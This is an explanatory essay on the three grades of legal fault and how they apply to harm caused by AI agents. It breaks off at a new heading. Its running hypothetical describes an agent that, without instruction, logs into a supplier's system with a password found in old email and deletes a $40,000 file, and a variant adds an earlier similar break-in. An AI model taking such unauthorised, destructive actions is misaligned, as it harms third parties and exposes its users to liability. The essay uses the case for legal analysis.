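# Mens rea, negligence and strict liability: three grades of legal fault, and harm caused by autonomous software

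## Crimes, civil wrongs and the three grades of fault

In law, fault is whatever makes a person answerable for a harm or a forbidden act. Common-law systems (English law and those that grew out of it) grade fault in three broad tiers. A person who does something forbidden on purpose, knowingly, or in conscious disregard of a serious risk has mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind". A person who fails to take the care a reasonable person would take is negligent, whether or not they noticed the danger. Under strict liability, a person answers for an act or a harm even though nobody has proved a guilty mind or carelessness.

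Judges and legislators developed these grades of fault for human beings and extended them to companies. Lawyers must now also apply them to harm caused by a software agent, an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and taking its own steps. ("Agent" here does not mean a legal representative.) The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gives a simple example in its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025). A person tells an agent to plan and book a holiday, and the agent picks the destination, searches for rooms, books the flights and downloads the boarding passes with little or no human input. The hard cases are those in which an agent takes a harmful step that no person chose.

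In a hypothetical case, a supplier owes a small importer an overdue refund, and the importer tells a software agent to recover it. Without being told to, the agent logs in to the supplier's computer system with a password it found in an old email and deletes an order file, which costs the supplier $40,000. If the importer had done this by hand, the supplier would have an obvious complaint against the importer for breaking in and destroying data, but the difficulty is that the importer asked only for the refund.

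### Who brings the case, and how it ends

The supplier could report the importer to the police, sue the importer, or do both. Only the government can start a criminal case in the US federal courts, according to the U.S. Courts' official guide *Criminal Cases*, and in England the state brings most prosecutions. A conviction leads to punishment, such as prison or a fine paid to the government. In a civil case, the party that claims to have been wronged brings the case, and is called the plaintiff in the US and the claimant in England. The U.S. Courts' companion guide *Civil Cases* explains that the plaintiff may ask for damages, which is money to compensate for the loss, or for an order that the defendant stop the harmful conduct.

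One event can lead to both a criminal and a civil case. *Civil or Criminal?*, from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, gives the example of a kidnapping. The government prosecutes the kidnapper, and the victim, who is not a party to that trial, may sue separately for damages. Punishment and compensation overlap a little, since a federal criminal sentence can include restitution, which is money for the victims.

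The standard of proof also differs. An American prosecutor must prove guilt "beyond a reasonable doubt", while a civil plaintiff needs only a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning the claim is more likely true than not. English courts apply much the same standards. A criminal jury must be "sure" of guilt, and a civil claimant must prove the case "on a balance of probabilities". Lawyers' unofficial nicknames for these are the 99% test and the 51% test, according to *Burden and standard of proof*, a glossary entry by ICLR, which publishes English law reports. *Are you sure?* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2026) reported survey evidence of a serious risk that jurors take "sure" to mean "absolutely certain", which is a higher standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

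Suppose the evidence makes it about 80% likely that the importer saw a message reporting the login and let the agent carry on. A civil court would treat that as a fact, but a criminal jury that was no surer would have to treat it as unproved. The same records could therefore support both a civil judgment against the importer and an acquittal.

The Open University's *Different levels of proof* gives the usual justification for the gap between the criminal and civil standards of proof. In a criminal case the state has huge resources and the defendant's liberty may be at stake, whereas the two sides in a civil case are, at least in theory, more evenly matched. That even match is often doubtful in AI cases. The Law Commission expects that a victim who has to explain why an AI system acted as it did will probably need expensive expert evidence, and that trade secrets may prevent the expert from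 getting the relevant technical data.

### What a case consists of

A crime traditionally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty mind. Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, a guide written for the US Congress, traces this pairing to a Latin maxim, possibly a thousand years old, that an act is not culpable unless the mind is guilty. The external element, called the actus reus, includes the prohibited act or omission, the circumstances that make it criminal and, for some crimes, a result. Dangerous conduct that kills someone may therefore be a different crime from the same conduct that happens to kill nobody, which may not be a crime at all.

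An element is a fact that a prosecutor or claimant must prove, and each element may have its own fault requirement. The Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that many US states drew on when revising their criminal law, sorts the outward elements of a crime into conduct, circumstances and results. Foster gives the example of an offence of knowingly killing a house pigeon. Under the Code's default rule, the prosecutor must prove the defendant knew both that he was killing something and that it was a house pigeon, unless the statute plainly removes the second requirement.

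The importer's case divides in the same way. Entering the system is conduct, the lack of the supplier's permission is a circumstance, and the loss of the file is a result. A different importer might tell an agent to log in to a supplier's system, honestly believing that the supplier has agreed to it. This importer intends the login but does not know that it is unauthorised. If the offence requires knowledge that the login is unauthorised, the prosecution fails, even though the login was deliberate.

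Civil claims also have elements, and the central one in negligence is a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or group. When many firms contribute to one system, it can be unclear which of them owe this duty. In the Law Commission's example of AI that helps to diagnose patients, the healthcare provider very likely owes the patients a duty. It is much less clear whether the company that prepared the training data owes them one, although its work may have affected the diagnosis more than anything the provider did.

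Duties can also come from a contract. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group that clarifies how English law applies to new technology, published a legal statement on AI harms. It separated responsibilities that parties take on voluntarily, mainly by contract, from liability that the law imposes, mainly through tort, the law of civil wrongs. According to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the taskforce expects contract to be the main way of allocating liability within an AI supply chain, and negligence to be the main route where there is no contract. The importer and the supplier trade with each other, so a contract between them may well affect the dispute before anyone argues about reasonable care.

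Causation links the defendant's conduct to the harm. According to the Law Commission, a court first asks whether the harm would have happened but for the conduct, and then whether it was a reasonably foreseeable consequence. A defendant may reply that some unconnected later event broke the chain of causation. Causation matters in criminal courts too. To convict someone of causing death by careless driving, a prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the careless driving caused the death.

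AI systems can make both steps harder. If nobody can find out why a system acted as it did, it is difficult to show that different training or closer supervision would have prevented the harm. A defendant might also argue that the system's unexpected action broke the chain of causation. An obvious weakness in that argument is that people use software agents because the agents choose their own actions, so they should expect some surprises.

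### The three tiers side by side

Lawyers use "mens rea" in different senses. In 2021 the plurality opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* listed four states of mind that can support criminal liability: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. On that usage, a merely careless person can have mens rea. Foster notes that terms such as "guilty mind" may cover matters that are "not really mental at all", and gives crimes of negligence as an example.

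From here on, "mens rea" has the narrower sense of purpose, knowledge or recklessness, and "criminal negligence" means carelessness gross enough to punish as a crime. The narrower sense is more useful for software because it separates the mental states a prosecutor must prove the defendant actually had from negligence, which requires no such proof. A person who never imagined what a software agent might do can still be negligent.

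The table sets out what a prosecutor or claimant must prove under each tier.

| Tier | The defendant's mind | The defendant's conduct | The harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mens rea | Purpose, knowledge or recklessness, for each element that carries such a requirement | The prohibited act or omission, in the circumstances that make it wrongful | Only where the offence or claim includes a result; then, that the conduct caused it |
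| Negligence | Nothing; it is enough that a reasonable person would have noticed the risk | A failure to take reasonable care (a gross failure, for criminal negligence); in a civil claim, also a duty of care | In a civil claim, foreseeable damage that the failure caused; in a crime, any result that the offence includes |
| Strict liability | Nothing | The act, activity or role that attracts liability, such as producing a defective product, generally however careful the defendant was | In a civil claim, damage that the act or product caused; in a crime, often nothing |

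Mens rea belongs roughly to criminal law, and negligence and strict liability to civil law. The Supreme Court drew a similar line in 1895, when it said that negligence could expose a defendant to a civil action but that criminal liability required an evil intent that actually existed in the defendant's mind. The Court cited the passage again in 2015, and The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reproduces it.

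There are exceptions for all three grades, however. An English claimant who sues over the "knowing receipt" of trust property must prove what the recipient knew, although the claim is civil. Negligent breaches of certain US limits on water pollution are crimes. Strict liability appears in criminal law, in the "public welfare" or "regulatory" offences that Foster describes, and in civil law, where European countries have made producers liable for defective products since the 1980s. It is therefore safer to ask separately, about any incident, which grade of fault applies and whether the case is criminal or civil.

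### Why the defendant is never the software

A software agent cannot be the defendant in any of these cases. To sue or be sued, a party needs legal personality, the ability to hold rights and owe obligations in its own name. Humans and companies have it but AI systems do not, and the Law Commission concludes that nobody can sue or prosecute an AI system. The UK taskforce worked from the same premise. Bristows' *Can AI be sued?* says that under the taskforce's draft statement, responsibility must fall on natural or legal persons.

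Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have enacted laws denying AI legal personhood, and Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an essay in The Regulatory Review, gives these dates and criticises such laws as premature and too categorical.

Legislators and courts could give software legal personality, which does not depend on being human or having a mind. Some temples in India and a river in New Zealand have it. In 2017 the European Parliament asked whether robots needed a new legal category. Experts in AI and other fields replied in an open letter that legal personality for robots would be ethically and legally inappropriate, and the idea had gone no further by the time of the Law Commission's paper.

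The Law Commission lists arguments for and against giving AI legal personality. Personality could give victims a defendant where they might otherwise have none, and could encourage innovation by separating developers from liability for their systems. A main objection is that developers could use the system to shield themselves from liability. If the supplier won a $40,000 judgment against an agent that owns nothing, the supplier would recover nothing. Someone would have to provide the agent with funds or insurance, and a legislature that can require this can also make that person directly liable. Personality therefore seems unnecessary for compensation, though this doesn't settle whether software could have a guilty mind.

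For now, each grade of fault applies to the people and companies involved with the software. The developer builds the AI system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user gives it a task. One company may fill all three roles, or many may share them. The Law Commission counts seven stages, from collecting data to monitoring the finished system, and notes that a separate body may handle each one, possibly in a different country. Where an offence requires knowledge, a person must have that knowledge. Information in the system's records or memory does not count on its own.

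Software can therefore cause harm for which no person meets the fault requirement, even though the same conduct would be a wrong if a person had done it. This is a responsibility gap, which the Law Commission calls a "liability gap". People often cause each other harm for which nobody is liable, so such a gap is not necessarily a defect in the law. The Law Commission argues that what matters is whether a particular gap is unsatisfactory, given the purposes of civil and criminal liability.

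### The facts that would matter about the importer

In the invented case the importer is the user. For each of the three tiers, a lawyer would look at different facts about what the importer thought, did and was responsible for.

Under mens rea, the lawyer would look for evidence of what the importer actually thought. Did the importer want the agent to get into the supplier's system, or realise that it was about to? Did the importer remember that the old email contained a password, and know that the agent could read it? Had the agent done something similar on an earlier task? If a message reported the login, did the importer read it before the agent deleted the file? The entry and the deletion need separate answers, because someone could foresee the entry without foreseeing the deletion.

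Under negligence, the lawyer would compare the importer with a reasonably careful business in its position, and evidence of settings, warnings and costs is more useful than evidence of what anyone was thinking. The lawyer would ask what access the importer gave the agent, whether the task needed it, and what the developer had said about the agent's behaviour. Another question is whether the importer could have required approval before the agent used a password or deleted anything, and how much trouble that would have been. The lawyer would also ask whether the importer owed the supplier a duty of care, and whether the precaution in question would have saved the file. The supplier's own conduct may matter too, for instance if it had left an old password working or kept no copy of the file.

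Under strict liability, most of that evidence no longer matters. The lawyer would ask whether a statute or line of cases makes someone in the importer's position liable for this kind of event, and whether it covers a loss like the supplier's $40,000. If the rule concerns defective products, the lawyer would need to know whether the agent counts as a product, whether it was defective, and who produced it. The importer may then be the wrong defendant.

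## Purpose, knowledge and recklessness

Criminal lawyers distinguish between an importer who wanted the agent to break in, one who expected it to, and one who worried that it might. In everyday speech, people might say that all three "knew" what the agent would do, but the importer's crime, if there is one, can depend on which state of mind the prosecutor proves.

Before 1962, American lawyers had no agreed vocabulary for a defendant's state of mind. *Sorting Guilty Minds* (Shen, Hoffman and colleagues, 2011) describes terms that overlapped and conflicted, sometimes between courts in the same legal system. The American Law Institute, an association of lawyers, judges and academics, replaced them with four states of mind in section 2.02 of its Model Penal Code: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Some states, including New Hampshire, enacted the scheme almost word for word (New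 Hampshire General Court, *General Requirements of Culpability*).

### The American definitions

The Code's wording varies with the kind of element, so "knowing" a present fact means something different from "knowing" a future result.

| State of mind | Towards the person's own conduct | Towards a circumstance | Towards a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the person's conscious object to engage in conduct of that nature | The person is aware that it exists, or believes or hopes that it does | It is the person's conscious object to cause it |
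| Knowledge | The person is aware that the conduct is of that nature | The person is aware that it exists | The person is aware that the conduct is practically certain to cause it |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that the element exists | The same | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk that it will result |

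Purpose depends on what the person is trying to achieve, and the odds of success don't matter. A poor shot who fires at a rival from half a mile away, trying to kill him, acts with purpose even if he expects to miss.

Knowledge of a result depends heavily on how likely the result is, but the Code gives no figure for "practically certain". Shen and colleagues ask whether it means close to 100%, 90%, or something else.

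Recklessness also requires that disregarding the risk be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. No fixed percentage makes a risk "substantial". *The Language of Mens Rea* (Ginther, Shen and colleagues, 2014) quotes an example from the Colorado Supreme Court. Someone who puts one bullet in a revolver, points it at another person's head and pulls the trigger takes a substantial risk of killing, although the chance is only one in six. A high chance of trivial harm may not be a substantial risk. The risk must also be unjustifiable, so a surgeon who performs an operation that will very likely kill the patient is not reckless if the patient has no safer chance of survival.

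The states are ranked, so if an offence requires recklessness, proof of knowledge or purpose is also enough, and if it requires knowledge, proof of purpose is enough. If an offence has no stated fault requirement, the Code requires the prosecutor to prove at least recklessness. Proof of negligence, meaning that the person should have been aware of the risk but was not, is not enough in that case.

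### Intention and recklessness in English law

English lawyers usually speak of "intention" instead of purpose, and the English term is wider because it can include a result the defendant did not want. The leading case is *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. Murder in England requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious injury, and the prosecution accepted that Woollin had wanted neither. The trial judge told the jurors they could still find intention if Woollin must have realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder.

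The House of Lords replaced the conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn, who gave the main opinion, said that the judge's phrase had blurred the line between intention and recklessness. vLex's *R v Woollin* reproduces the proper direction, which came from an earlier case, *Nedrick*. Where a defendant may not have wanted the result, jurors may find intention only if they are sure that death or serious harm was virtually certain, "barring some unforeseen intervention", and that the defendant realised this.

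Someone who meets that test would have "knowledge" of the result in American terms. But an English jury has slightly more freedom. According to the study guide PastPaperHero, the later case *R v Matthews and Alleyne* established that jurors who are sure of both points may find intention but do not have to.

English judges once accepted much less in murder cases. In 1974, in *Hyam*, the House of Lords upheld the murder conviction of a woman who had burned down her love rival's house and killed the rival's children. The jury had only needed to find that she knew death or serious injury was highly probable. The House split three to two, and each judge in the majority gave a different test. Today a jury could not find intention merely because she foresaw a high probability of death or serious injury.

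English judges have also widened the meaning of recklessness and then narrowed it again. In *R v Cunningham* (1957), a man tore a gas meter off a cellar wall to steal the money inside, and the escaping gas made a woman in the neighbouring house ill. The appeal court quashed his conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that "malicious" meant "wicked". The prosecution should have been required to prove that he foresaw that kind of harm and went ahead anyway.

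In 1981 the House of Lords extended recklessness, at least for criminal damage, to people who had not foreseen any risk. The defendant, Caldwell, had got drunk and set fire to the hotel where he worked. The Lords held that a person who created an obvious risk of damage was reckless even if he had given it no thought.

That test lasted until *R v G & R* in 2003. Two boys aged 11 and 12 had lit newspapers outside a Co-op shop, thrown them under a bin and left, assuming the fire would burn itself out. It spread to the shop and caused more than £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed the boys' convictions and overruled *Caldwell*. The prosecution must now prove that the defendant was aware of a risk, and that taking it was unreasonable in the circumstances the defendant knew about.

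English and American lawyers agree that a reckless person has noticed the risk. But the English threshold is lower in that the risk need not be "substantial" and taking it need not be a "gross deviation" from a standard of conduct.

### Different states of mind for different facts

Johnson points out in *Rethinking the Presumption of Mens Rea* that older laws often had one mental state for the whole offence. Lawyers who follow the Model Penal Code instead ask which mental state applies to each material element, which is called element analysis. Material elements don't include facts such as which court has jurisdiction, so if the supplier's server turns out to be in another state, nobody needs to prove that the importer knew it.

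A legislature can require knowledge of one fact and only recklessness about another. Under section 3 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, the defendant must know that what they are doing to a computer is unauthorised, but need only be reckless about whether it will impair the computer or block access to data.

Suppose the importer had personally logged in to the supplier's system with the old password and moved folders to find the refund. If the importer knew they had no permission and saw that moving the folders might make a file unusable, the offence is complete, even if the importer hoped nothing would go wrong. It would not help that the importer didn't know acting without permission was a crime, because under the Code, as in England, ignorance of the criminal law is not usually a defence.

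Legislators often write a single word such as "knowingly" and leave judges to decide which elements of the offence it applies to. Under the Code, it normally applies to every material element, as in the house pigeon example. Federal judges have no general statute like this, so they have to interpret each offence. In *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), the Supreme Court held that "knowingly" in a law against trafficking in child pornography applied to the performer's age as well as to the act of sending the film. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), however, an appeals court applied "intentionally" in a computer crime statute only to the unauthorised access, so Morris could be guilty even if he had not intended the damage that followed.

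### Motive, foresight and two hard cases

A motive is a person's reason for acting. Someone who destroys a company's records to protest its conduct and someone who does it out of spite both have the purpose of destroying them. Motive may help prove what a person was trying to do and may affect the sentence, but it is not normally an element of the crime.

A man insures a parcel, puts a bomb in it and sends it by air to collect the insurance money. The money is his motive, and destroying the parcel is his purpose. The crew's deaths are not his purpose, since his plan would succeed just as well if they survived, and he would be glad if they did. Under the Code, he still kills knowingly, because he is aware that the deaths are practically certain, and a knowing killing is murder. An English jury could reach the same result under *Woollin*.

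The case is harder if he posts the parcel knowing that its cheap detonator will fail half the time. The deaths are then certain only if the bomb works, so on a literal reading of the Code he is reckless. American prosecutors can still charge murder, because the Code counts a reckless killing as murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. English law has no such category, and Lord Steyn accepted that a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the disposal team may not have foreseen that death as virtually certain, and so may escape a murder conviction. He thought this tolerable because the verdict would be manslaughter, for which a judge can impose a life sentence.

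A person can also intend a result that is very unlikely, because foresight matters only when the result was not the person's aim. In a textbook problem from Oxford University Press, Peter sets out to kill Olive with a plan that he expects to fail, and she dies. He still intended to kill her. Bob sets fire to Peter's house to frighten him, and Peter dies. Bob probably did not intend to kill, although his act was obviously dangerous.

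The other hard case is a driver who looks down to change the music and hits a cyclist, without ever having thought that anyone might be there. The driver did not consciously disregard the danger, however obvious it was, so is not reckless under the Code or the test in *R v G*. The driver may well be negligent, and both countries have driving offences that do not require awareness of the risk.

Many people find this too lenient. A driver who doesn't think about cyclists because he doesn't care about them seems no better than one who thinks of them and takes a chance. *Caldwell* gave courts a way to treat the indifferent driver as reckless, but its test also covered two children who may not have been able to see the danger. The Code makes a narrower exception for drunkenness. Someone who fails to notice a risk because they chose to get drunk, and would have noticed it sober, counts as reckless.

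A prosecutor may also be able to rely on the driver's earlier state of mind. If the driver noticed before setting off that the brakes were failing but had forgotten by the time of the crash, the decision to set off may still have been reckless. This matters for software agents because people usually make the important decisions before the agent starts work.

### Wilful blindness, and how jurors infer a state of mind

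Courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. A defendant is wilfully blind if they believe a fact is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. For example, a courier who strongly suspects that a suitcase contains drugs might avoid opening it so as not to find out.

The US Supreme Court set out the requirements for willful blindness, a concept it borrowed from criminal law, in the civil case *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court held that the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it, so merely failing to investigate is not enough.

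Under the Model Penal Code, a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. No deliberate step is necessary, so a courier who thinks the case almost certainly contains drugs knows that it does, whether or not he had a chance to look. Both rules concern existing facts. For a future result, the Code still requires practical certainty.

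In most cases the defendant has not admitted to any of this, and Shen and colleagues point out that no witness ever testifies that the defendant was "consciously aware of a substantial risk". Jurors have to infer the defendant's state of mind from the act itself and its circumstances, such as what the defendant had seen, said and done beforehand. They also tend to ask what they would have been thinking in the defendant's place. That is often sensible, but it can turn a test of what the defendant foresaw into a test of what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

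The House of Lords made that change openly in 1960, in the case of Smith, who had driven off with a policeman clinging to his car. The policeman died. The court held that Smith must be taken to have foreseen whatever a reasonable person would have foreseen. After severe criticism, Parliament reversed this rule in the Criminal Justice Act 1967, and English jurors must now decide from all the evidence what the defendant actually intended or foresaw. They can still reason that a danger was so obvious that the defendant must have seen it, but they can also believe a defendant who says he did not.

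### Whether people can tell the states apart

All this assumes that jurors can tell the mental states apart once a judge has explained them. Shen and colleagues tested that assumption in 2010 with 1,326 American adults, recruited online from 47 states. They wrote 30 very short stories in which a man called John causes some harm. Each story had five versions, in which John acts purposely, knowingly, recklessly, negligently or blamelessly. In one story, he drops planks on a bike trail and two cyclists crash. In the reckless version, he is aware of a substantial risk that cyclists will hit the planks but leaves them there because he wants to start his carpentry. Nobody read more than one version of the same story. Nine criminal law professors who checked the stories picked the intended state of mind 84% of the time.

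In one experiment, 201 people read the legal definitions beside each story and chose the one that fitted. They were right 78% of the time when the character acted purposely and 88% when he was blameless. They did worse with the mental states in between, scoring 50% for knowledge, 40% for recklessness and 48% for negligence. Random guessing would have scored 20%.

Other groups rated how much John deserved to be punished, from 0 to 9. They punished purposeful harm the most and blameless harm the least, with negligent harm just above blameless, as the Code's drafters would have expected. But they gave knowing and reckless harm about the same punishment. The ratings for the two differed significantly in only six of the 30 stories, and in one of those the reckless John got the heavier punishment. Reading the definitions first or having them on screen throughout made no real difference.

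The wording may partly explain this. Many of the reckless stories said that John saw the risk and "chose" to ignore it. The knowing stories did not use that phrase, which may have made him sound worse. Ginther and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people. They took "consciously disregards" out of the definition of recklessness, and in one experiment they also removed references to choosing from the stories and made some of the risks sound less likely. Participants became significantly better at recognising recklessness, but recklessness and knowledge were still by far the hardest states to identify, and the punishments participants gave for the two still did not differ. Confusion is therefore probably not the whole explanation. Many people seem to see little moral difference between causing a harm they are sure of and causing one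 they know is a real risk.

*Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), a later set of studies, reported more encouraging results about jurors' abilities. With little or no training, participants could apply the Code's categories largely as the drafters had assumed. However, they tended to think recklessness was enough for punishment where legislatures and courts usually require knowledge. Jurors who share that view might convict a defendant who was only reckless.

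Jurors may do worse in court than participants did in these experiments, because the stories stated John's thoughts outright, which real evidence never does. Shen and colleagues and Ginther and colleagues also tested only results, such as a crash or an injury. People may find it easier to decide whether someone knew an existing fact, such as that a login was unauthorised.

In *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) looked for the difference between knowledge and recklessness in people placed in the defendant's position instead of the juror's. They scanned the brains of 40 people who were deciding whether to carry a suitcase through a checkpoint. Each person saw between one and five suitcases, exactly one of which held contraband, and would carry one at random. They knew they would be carrying contraband if there was only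 one suitcase, and that the risk was one in five if there were five. The researchers also varied the chance of a search from zero to 80%.

Half of the participants learned the chance of a search before they saw the suitcases. In that group, a statistical model using the scans was 71% accurate at identifying whether a person was facing one suitcase or five. For one suitcase versus two, it was 55% accurate, which was not significantly better than chance. In the other group, who saw the suitcases first, the model did no better than chance in any comparison.

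The result is some evidence that certainty and awareness of a risk are different states in the brain, at least when the risk is well short of certainty. It doesn't help in a trial, because nobody scans a defendant's brain during the crime. The failure with two suitcases also fits the legal difficulty. Certainty is easy to tell from a small risk, but lawyers have to draw a line somewhere on a continuous scale of risk.

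### What the importer knew

Suppose the importer is one person who runs the business alone, and leave aside whether the agent's login would count as the importer's own act. From the importer's point of view, the login and the deletion are possible results of starting the task. The lack of permission is a circumstance, and the importer knows about it because the supplier has never agreed to let anyone in. It is unclear what the importer foresaw, which could range from never having thought about a break-in to being sure of one.

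In the first case, the importer has had no warning, because the agent has sent invoices and polite reminders for months without doing anything odd. The importer gives it access to the business's email and asks it to recover the refund, without thinking about the old passwords stored there. This importer has no purpose, knowledge or recklessness about the login or the deletion. A more careful business might have thought of the danger, but that is an argument about negligence.

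Now suppose the importer had read a general warning from the developer that agents sometimes exceed their instructions. The importer then knows of a risk, but a vague one, covering anything from a badly worded email to a break-in. Under the Code, the importer is reckless only if they consciously disregard a substantial risk of the particular element, such as an unauthorised login. A general warning is probably not enough by itself. If it were, almost everyone who read the warning would be reckless whenever an agent misbehaved, and people who didn't read it would be safer from liability.

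An English prosecutor would have a somewhat easier task, since the risk need not be substantial, but would still have to show that the importer had this kind of harm in mind. The warning does not show this, but other evidence could. For instance, the importer might have written to a colleague, "I hope it doesn't start trying those old passwords", and then turned off the setting that made the agent ask for approval.

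An earlier incident makes the clearest difference to the importer's fault. A month ago, while chasing a different debt, the agent found a password in the importer's email and used it to enter a customer's system. The customer complained and the importer apologised. The importer now gives the agent the refund task, with the same access and still no approval step. If the agent did this on one of its last ten such tasks, the importer has reason to expect roughly a one-in-ten chance of another break-in, which a few minutes' work could prevent. A jury could well find that the importer consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, which would make it reckless about the login from this point, if not earlier.

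Lawmakers drew a similar line long before software existed. Shen and colleagues quote the laws of King Alfred, which follow the Book of Exodus on an ox that gores someone to death. The owner was to be put to death if he knew the ox was in the habit of goring and failed to shut it in, but was not liable if he had not known of the habit.

Recklessness about the deletion is a separate question. In the earlier incident the agent only logged in and looked around. The importer may have foreseen another intrusion without imagining that the agent would delete a file, and would then be reckless only about the login. If the agent had also damaged the customer's data in that incident, it would be much harder for the importer to deny foreseeing that risk.

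Even this importer does not know, when starting the task, that the agent will break in. A one-in-ten chance, or even one in two, is far from practical certainty. Wilful blindness cannot substitute for knowledge at that point, because no login has happened yet. Once the agent is running, it could. If the importer comes to believe that the agent is probably inside the supplier's system, and switches off the alerts to avoid finding out, a court could treat that as knowledge. An importer who never got round to reading the alerts has not deliberately avoided finding out, though under the Code a belief that the login was highly probable would be enough for knowledge.

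An importer who reads an alert about the login does know of it, and is in a much worse position if they then let the agent carry on. The deletion is still only a risk, unless the importer can see that it is about to happen. Purpose would require something more, such as an instruction to get into the supplier's system if the refund had not arrived by Friday. The condition makes no difference under the Code, so the importer would have the purpose of gaining access, though not of deleting anything.

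## Negligence: reasonable care, and what it asks of those who build and run AI

The supplier can still sue an importer who never thought about the passwords in the old emails, because a negligence claim does not depend on what the importer noticed.

### The elements of the claim

In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) divides an American negligence claim into duty, breach, factual cause, proximate cause and injury. One of Abungu's examples shows what each element involves. A hospital lets a software agent schedule its operations, the agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. Suppose the family sues the agent's developer.

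A judge decides whether the developer had a duty to take reasonable care to protect people like this patient. If it had none, the family loses, however badly the developer behaved. The jury normally decides breach, which means whether the developer fell short of reasonable care, perhaps by releasing the agent without testing it on emergency cases. To prove factual cause, the family must show that the patient would probably have lived if the developer had done those tests. The jury also considers proximate cause, which limits liability by asking whether the death was the same general kind of harm that made the conduct careless. Finally, the family must have suffered an injury or loss that the law compensates, so a developer that skips its tests but harms nobody owes no damages.

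English courts follow much the same steps, but lawyers there usually call proximate cause "remoteness", and a judge normally decides the whole case without a jury.

Negligence law also sometimes limits recovery for purely economic loss, which is money lost without injury to a person or damage to property (Herbosch 2025, *Liability for AI Agents*). Courts protect people more strongly against bodily injury, and Abungu's proposals cover only personal injury. Someone who loses only money because of a software agent may therefore find it harder to recover than the patient's family would.

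### The reasonable person

The standard of care is objective, meaning it does not vary with the defendant's intelligence or good intentions. The classic English case is *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837). Menlove built a hay rick near the edge of his land, close to Vaughan's cottages. Badly stacked hay can heat up and catch fire by itself, and for five weeks people warned Menlove that this rick was dangerous. He had insured his stock, and when someone advised him to take the rick down, he said "he would chance it". He did cut a chimney through the hay, which may have made things worse. The rick caught fire, and the flames spread to his barn and stables and then destroyed the cottages.

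Menlove's lawyers argued that the jury should have asked only whether he had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment. If he had, they said, he should not be held responsible for the misfortune of lacking "the highest order of intelligence". The court refused him a new trial. Chief Justice Tindal said that a standard based on each person's judgment would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and he kept to the rule requiring the caution that a man of ordinary prudence would observe.

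The standard of reasonable care is hard on people who are doing their best, but a neighbour whose cottages burn down suffers the same loss. Courts make some allowance for children and for physical disabilities. They also expect more of people with special skills, so a doctor must be as careful as a reasonably competent doctor. They make no allowance for a business owner who knows nothing about software agents. The court would ask what a reasonable business would have found out before giving an agent access to its email.

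### When a precaution is worth its cost

Reasonable care requires some precautions, but not every possible one. The best-known test for which ones are required comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), an American appeal about a sunken barge.

In January 1944, six barges broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor after two men from a tug had adjusted the ropes. One barge, the *Anna C*, drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near her bottom, and she sank with a cargo of flour. Nobody was on board to notice the leak. The bargee, the man employed to look after her, had been away for 21 hours, and he later made up a story to explain his absence.

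Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too, since that would reduce the owner's compensation. He wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner is negligent if it leaves out a precaution for which

B < P × L.

Suppose a company could pay $30,000 for an expert review of a software agent before releasing it, and a failure would cost other people $4 million. If the chance of failure is 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.005 × $4 million, or $20,000. That is less than the review costs, so the company is not negligent if it skips the review. At a 1% chance, the expected loss is $40,000, and the company should pay for the review. The break-even point is 0.75%.

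These sums hold only if the review is certain to prevent the failure. If it would prevent only half of failures, then at a 1% risk it reduces the expected loss by $20,000, and the company again has no duty to buy it. So the relevant probability is how much the precaution reduces the risk.

The formula can also require more of a developer than of its customers. If ten customers each have a 0.1% chance of causing a $4 million loss, the expected loss is $4,000 per customer, so none of them has to buy a $30,000 review. But the developer would have to buy the review if it protected all ten, because their combined expected loss is $40,000.

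Hand himself used no figures, and his ruling was narrow. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour, where tugs were constantly moving barges, it was fair to require a bargee to be on board during daylight working hours unless he had an excuse. He remarked that the barge must not be "the bargee's prison", and left open whether anyone had to be there at night.

Often nobody has a good estimate of P for a new AI system. Abungu also cites a moral objection from the legal scholar Gregory Keating, who argues that people owe each other more than cost-efficient care where physical harm is concerned, because such harm can take away a person's ability to act at all. Even without reliable numbers, the formula still explains why a court may expect someone to guard against a remote danger when doing so takes very little money or effort.

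*Carroll Towing* also illustrates factual cause. Hand found that a bargee on board would not have stopped the barges from breaking loose, because the men from the tug would have ignored him. But the bargee would have found the leak, and two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the *Anna C* afloat. The owner therefore recovered the full cost of the propeller damage but bore a third of the loss from the sinking. With a software agent, an approval step might likewise have prevented some of the damage but not the rest.

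### When carelessness becomes a crime

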